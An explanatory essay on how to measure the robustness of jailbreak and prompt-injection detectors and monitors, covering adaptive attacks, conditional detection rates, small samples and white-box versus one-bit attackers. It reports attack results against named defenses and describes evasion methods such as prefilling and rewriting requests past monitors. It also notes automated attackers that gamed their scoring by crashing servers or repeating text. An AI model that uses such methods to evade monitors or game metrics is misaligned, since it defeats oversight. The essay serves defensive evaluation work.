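A claim of robustness means little without details of the attacker's access and budget. Knowing how the defense works can by itself raise an attacker's success rate substantially. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON in 76% of cases without a description of the defense, and in 95% with a full description.

An adaptive attack can still be weak, so a detector that withstands one may not be robust. JBShield's developers tested an attack meant to weaken the toxic signal that their detector reads, and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar went through three versions of their own attack on JBShield, each designed to address the weaknesses of the last, and reached an average success rate of 46% across five configurations. Their replacement detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the prompts from that attack. Because those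 prompts had been built to beat JBShield, Derya and Sunar designed new attacks to test the replacement.

Adding a second detector also changes the defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that researchers often confuse:

- If an attacker can tailor a prompt to each detector, which harmful requests get past each one?
- If both detectors see the same prompts, do they miss the same ones?
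- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole system?

Testing two detectors separately doesn't show whether a single prompt can evade both. Suppose one prompt gets a request past a probe but not past a text classifier, and a second prompt gets the same request past the classifier but not the probe. Separate tests would count the request as a failure of both detectors, although neither prompt gets past the pair. Testing whether some third prompt could evade both requires an attack on the pair.

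### Judging harm and evasion on the same attempt

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts. The model gives a harmful answer in 60 of them, and the detector flags 70, including 35 of the 60:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| No harmful answer | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

It would be wrong to report that the detector catches 70% of attacks. Half of its flags fell on attempts that had failed anyway. The conditional detection rate counts only the attempts that did harm:

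$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmful}) = \frac{35}{60} \approx 58\%$$

The attacker succeeded in the 25 attempts that produced a harmful answer without a flag. Multiplying the two overall rates would give $0.60 \times 0.30 = 18\%$ instead of 25%, because the detector flagged attempts that produced a harmful answer less often than those that didn't.

The 70% figure can also rise without any improvement in the detector. If the attacker makes another 100 attempts that the model refuses and the detector flags, the share flagged rises to 170 out of 200, or 85%, but the same 25 harmful answers get through. The total number of flags also matters to a company that suspends accounts after repeated flags, so a good report includes the whole table.

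In Kramár and colleagues' tests of Gemini, an attack counted only if it evaded the monitor and an automated grader judged the answer harmful. The grader compared each answer with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training had given to the original request. If rewriting a request had made it harmless, the answer would fall short of this standard and the attack would not count.

When a generation-based probe stops an answer partway through, the grader should see only the text that reached the attacker. Grading the full answer might count an attack as successful when the attacker received only two harmless sentences. It is also a mistake to credit the detector for a flag raised after the dangerous part was sent.

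### False alarms on realistic traffic

A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so researchers have to compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. They should measure that rate on harmless traffic like that of the real service, including requests that closely resemble harmful ones. A threshold that rarely flags everyday chat can still block many legitimate questions about security or biology.

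Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on traffic from one Google product. They then set thresholds on requests from another product that didn't involve code, and tested on requests from that second product that did. This makes the test harder and closer to use by people the developers did not anticipate. Cybersecurity experts also selected and labeled harmless requests that look like attacks.

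Test data can overlap with training data in ways that are easy to miss. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attack prompts, each made by placing a short harmful request in a large amount of code. In 1,711 of them, the request matched one in the training data, so they removed these prompts and kept 436. A probe tested on all 2,147 might have scored well just by recognizing requests from its training data.

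### What small samples allow

Text attacks take long to run, so researchers often test them on only a few dozen requests. If a detector's true recall is $p$, the chance that it misses all $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest recall that is still reasonably compatible with zero detections:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A developer who reports no successful attacks in 20 attempts can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of about 14%, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try again. With no successes in 60 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 5%, and with none in 300, to about 1%.

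The attempts must be independent, so attacking the same 20 requests three times each may leave the limit close to 14%.

Testing an attack on more requests gives a more precise estimate of its success rate, but doesn't show how well a better attack would do. If an attack fails on all of 300 requests, its true success rate is probably below about 1%, yet a better attack on the same detector might still succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues found a gap like this between published results and their own. A few dozen successes are enough to show that a detector is weak, but showing that one is robust is much harder, because no number of failures rules out a better attack.

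### The Activation-Cone study

Mitra's comparison of activation-based defenses, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, includes several of these checks, but it also shows that they can't make up for faulty code. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the finding that defenses acting on the prompt's activations are blind to prefilling. The figures that follow therefore only illustrate how the measures work.

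Mitra trained a probe on the first few tokens of the answer and reported that it stopped 78% to 82% of standard prefilling attacks on each of seven models. On new attacks of the same general kind, Mitra counted only the attempts that had produced harmful text:

| Model | Conditional detection rate | Attack templates with any harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75% | 4 |
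| Mistral-7B | 61% | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B | undefined | 0 |

Seven scores that had been nearly identical now ranged from 0% to 100%. The table also shows a drawback of the conditional rate, which is based on very little data when few attacks succeed and is undefined when none do.

On each model, Mitra also tried 20 attacks that took the probe into account. On Llama, the probe reportedly stopped 65% of them, and 30% produced harmful output. With only 20 attempts, the true rate at which the probe stops such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. On Mistral, the probe stopped none, yet only 40% of the attacks produced harmful output. The other 60% failed for reasons unrelated to the probe, so counting every failed attack as a success for the defense would wrongly credit the probe with stopping 60%.

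In another test, the Llama probe stopped all 40 attacks. Mitra then put harmless requests into the same format as the attacks, and the probe stopped all of those too, so it was reacting to the format. The usual check would have missed this, because the probe's false-positive rate on 50 ordinary harmless prompts was 0%. (Zero out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, by the formula above.) Any test of a detector on attacks with a distinctive format should include harmless requests in that format.

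Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the faulty code. It holds that a defense that acts only when the activations at one layer look unusual will miss any attack whose activations at that layer look ordinary. This is close to true by definition. Only experiments can show whether an attacker can produce such activations and still get a harmful answer.

Independent checks matter for attacks too. Fort, for example, found the bug in the first evaluation of the image defense. Researchers who release their code, prompts and individual results make such errors much easier to correct.

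### Success as a curve

A success rate alone doesn't show how much effort the attack took. In 29 scenarios studied by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded in 69% after 800 queries, but made most of its progress in the first 100 to 200. Stopping the test at 20 queries would have made the defense look much stronger, while continuing to 5,000 might have given about the same result as stopping at 800.

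The average number of queries can also mislead. With PIGuard protecting GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search took 82 queries, but that figure excludes the 51% of searches that never succeeded. Plotting the share of searches that have succeeded against the number of queries shows both how many succeed and how many queries they take.

Researchers also need to measure the success rate for each request separately, because the average doesn't determine how often an attacker succeeds over repeated tries. If every request has a 20% chance of success per try, an attacker who makes ten independent tries at each will succeed at least once on about 89% of them ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). If half the requests have a 40% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 20%, but the attacker will succeed on only about 50%.

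### Are white-box tests too strict?

Developers can object that white-box tests assume a very rare kind of attacker, since customers of a hosted model lack access to its weights and activations. A company that rejected every probe with a white-box weakness would have no probes, and it would lose a defense that takes little compute and stops most ordinary jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues think a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't provide true security. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also want companies to give human testers full details of the defenses.

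Attackers with restricted access also keep getting better. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present an attack that needs only one-bit access. They believe it is the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Before it existed, a developer could have run every known automated attack of this kind, seen them all fail, and wrongly concluded that the detector was robust.

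The objection is right about what a successful white-box attack proves, though. The two kinds of test are informative in opposite cases:

| Attacker's access | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The detector has a weakness, but customers may be unable to exploit it | Good evidence of robustness, provided the attack is strong |
| One-bit | Customers with enough skill can beat the detector | Weak evidence, because a better search might succeed |

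A successful white-box attack is enough to support the first view. Supporting the second requires curves that plot success against effort for attackers with a customer's access. The third view is the most demanding because it claims that a signal survives attempts to remove it. Supporting it requires strong white-box attacks that fail.

More access doesn't always make an attack stronger. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based text attacks unreliable. Against a defense that adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and their reinforcement-learning attack 98%. A white-box test should therefore include methods that don't use gradients.

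### People and AI systems as attackers

In each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues gave to both people and an automated search, at least one person succeeded, sometimes with as few as 50 queries. The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search.

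The success rate of contest entries alone is also weak evidence of how well a defense works. For example, 23.8% of entries succeeded in a challenge where PromptGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 9.3% succeeded in the challenge without PromptGuard. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, people of different skill entered the two challenges, or entrants repeated prompts that had already worked.

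In other data, automated attacks did better than manual ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people across 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled, which could explain part of the gap. The same paper cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges on which leading models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones.

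Kramár and colleagues at Google had more modest results with the company's AlphaEvolve system. They used it to improve the instructions for a language model that rewrites harmful requests to get past their monitor, and the success rate of a single rewrite rose from 20% to 26%.

They also tested whether the attacking model learned from feedback. For each of 100 requests, they ran the attack 20 times, giving the model up to ten turns and telling it after each one whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. If $M$ of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, then $T$ fresh attempts without feedback would succeed at least once with probability

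$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{20}\right)^T$$

Averaged over the requests, fresh attempts did better than attempts with feedback at every number of turns above one, including with AlphaEvolve's improved instructions. When the model was shown successes and failures from other runs, attempts with feedback did better, but by a negligible margin. Elaborate attacks should therefore always be compared with repeated fresh attempts, since gains that come only from making more attempts can be mistaken for learning.

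The result doesn't mean that monitors resist attackers who learn, because Blandfort and Graham's GPT-5 attacker improved greatly with feedback. However, that attacker could choose its own subject and didn't have to jailbreak a model. The two results may differ because of the task, the attacking model, or how much each attacker learned about why an attempt failed.

Automated attackers can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In early runs by Kramár and colleagues, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the metric counted a missing answer as a successful attack. They changed the metric and recommend tracking several measures that the system isn't optimizing. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem when an attacker trained by reinforcement learning earned high scores with meaningless repetition.

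AI systems have also begun to design the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes automated research that discovered new attack algorithms for language models, which its title calls state of the art. If such systems keep improving, a test result will go out of date even when the detector stays the same. A developer who tested a detector with an automated attacker from 2025 would have to repeat the test with a current one before claiming that the detector is still robust.
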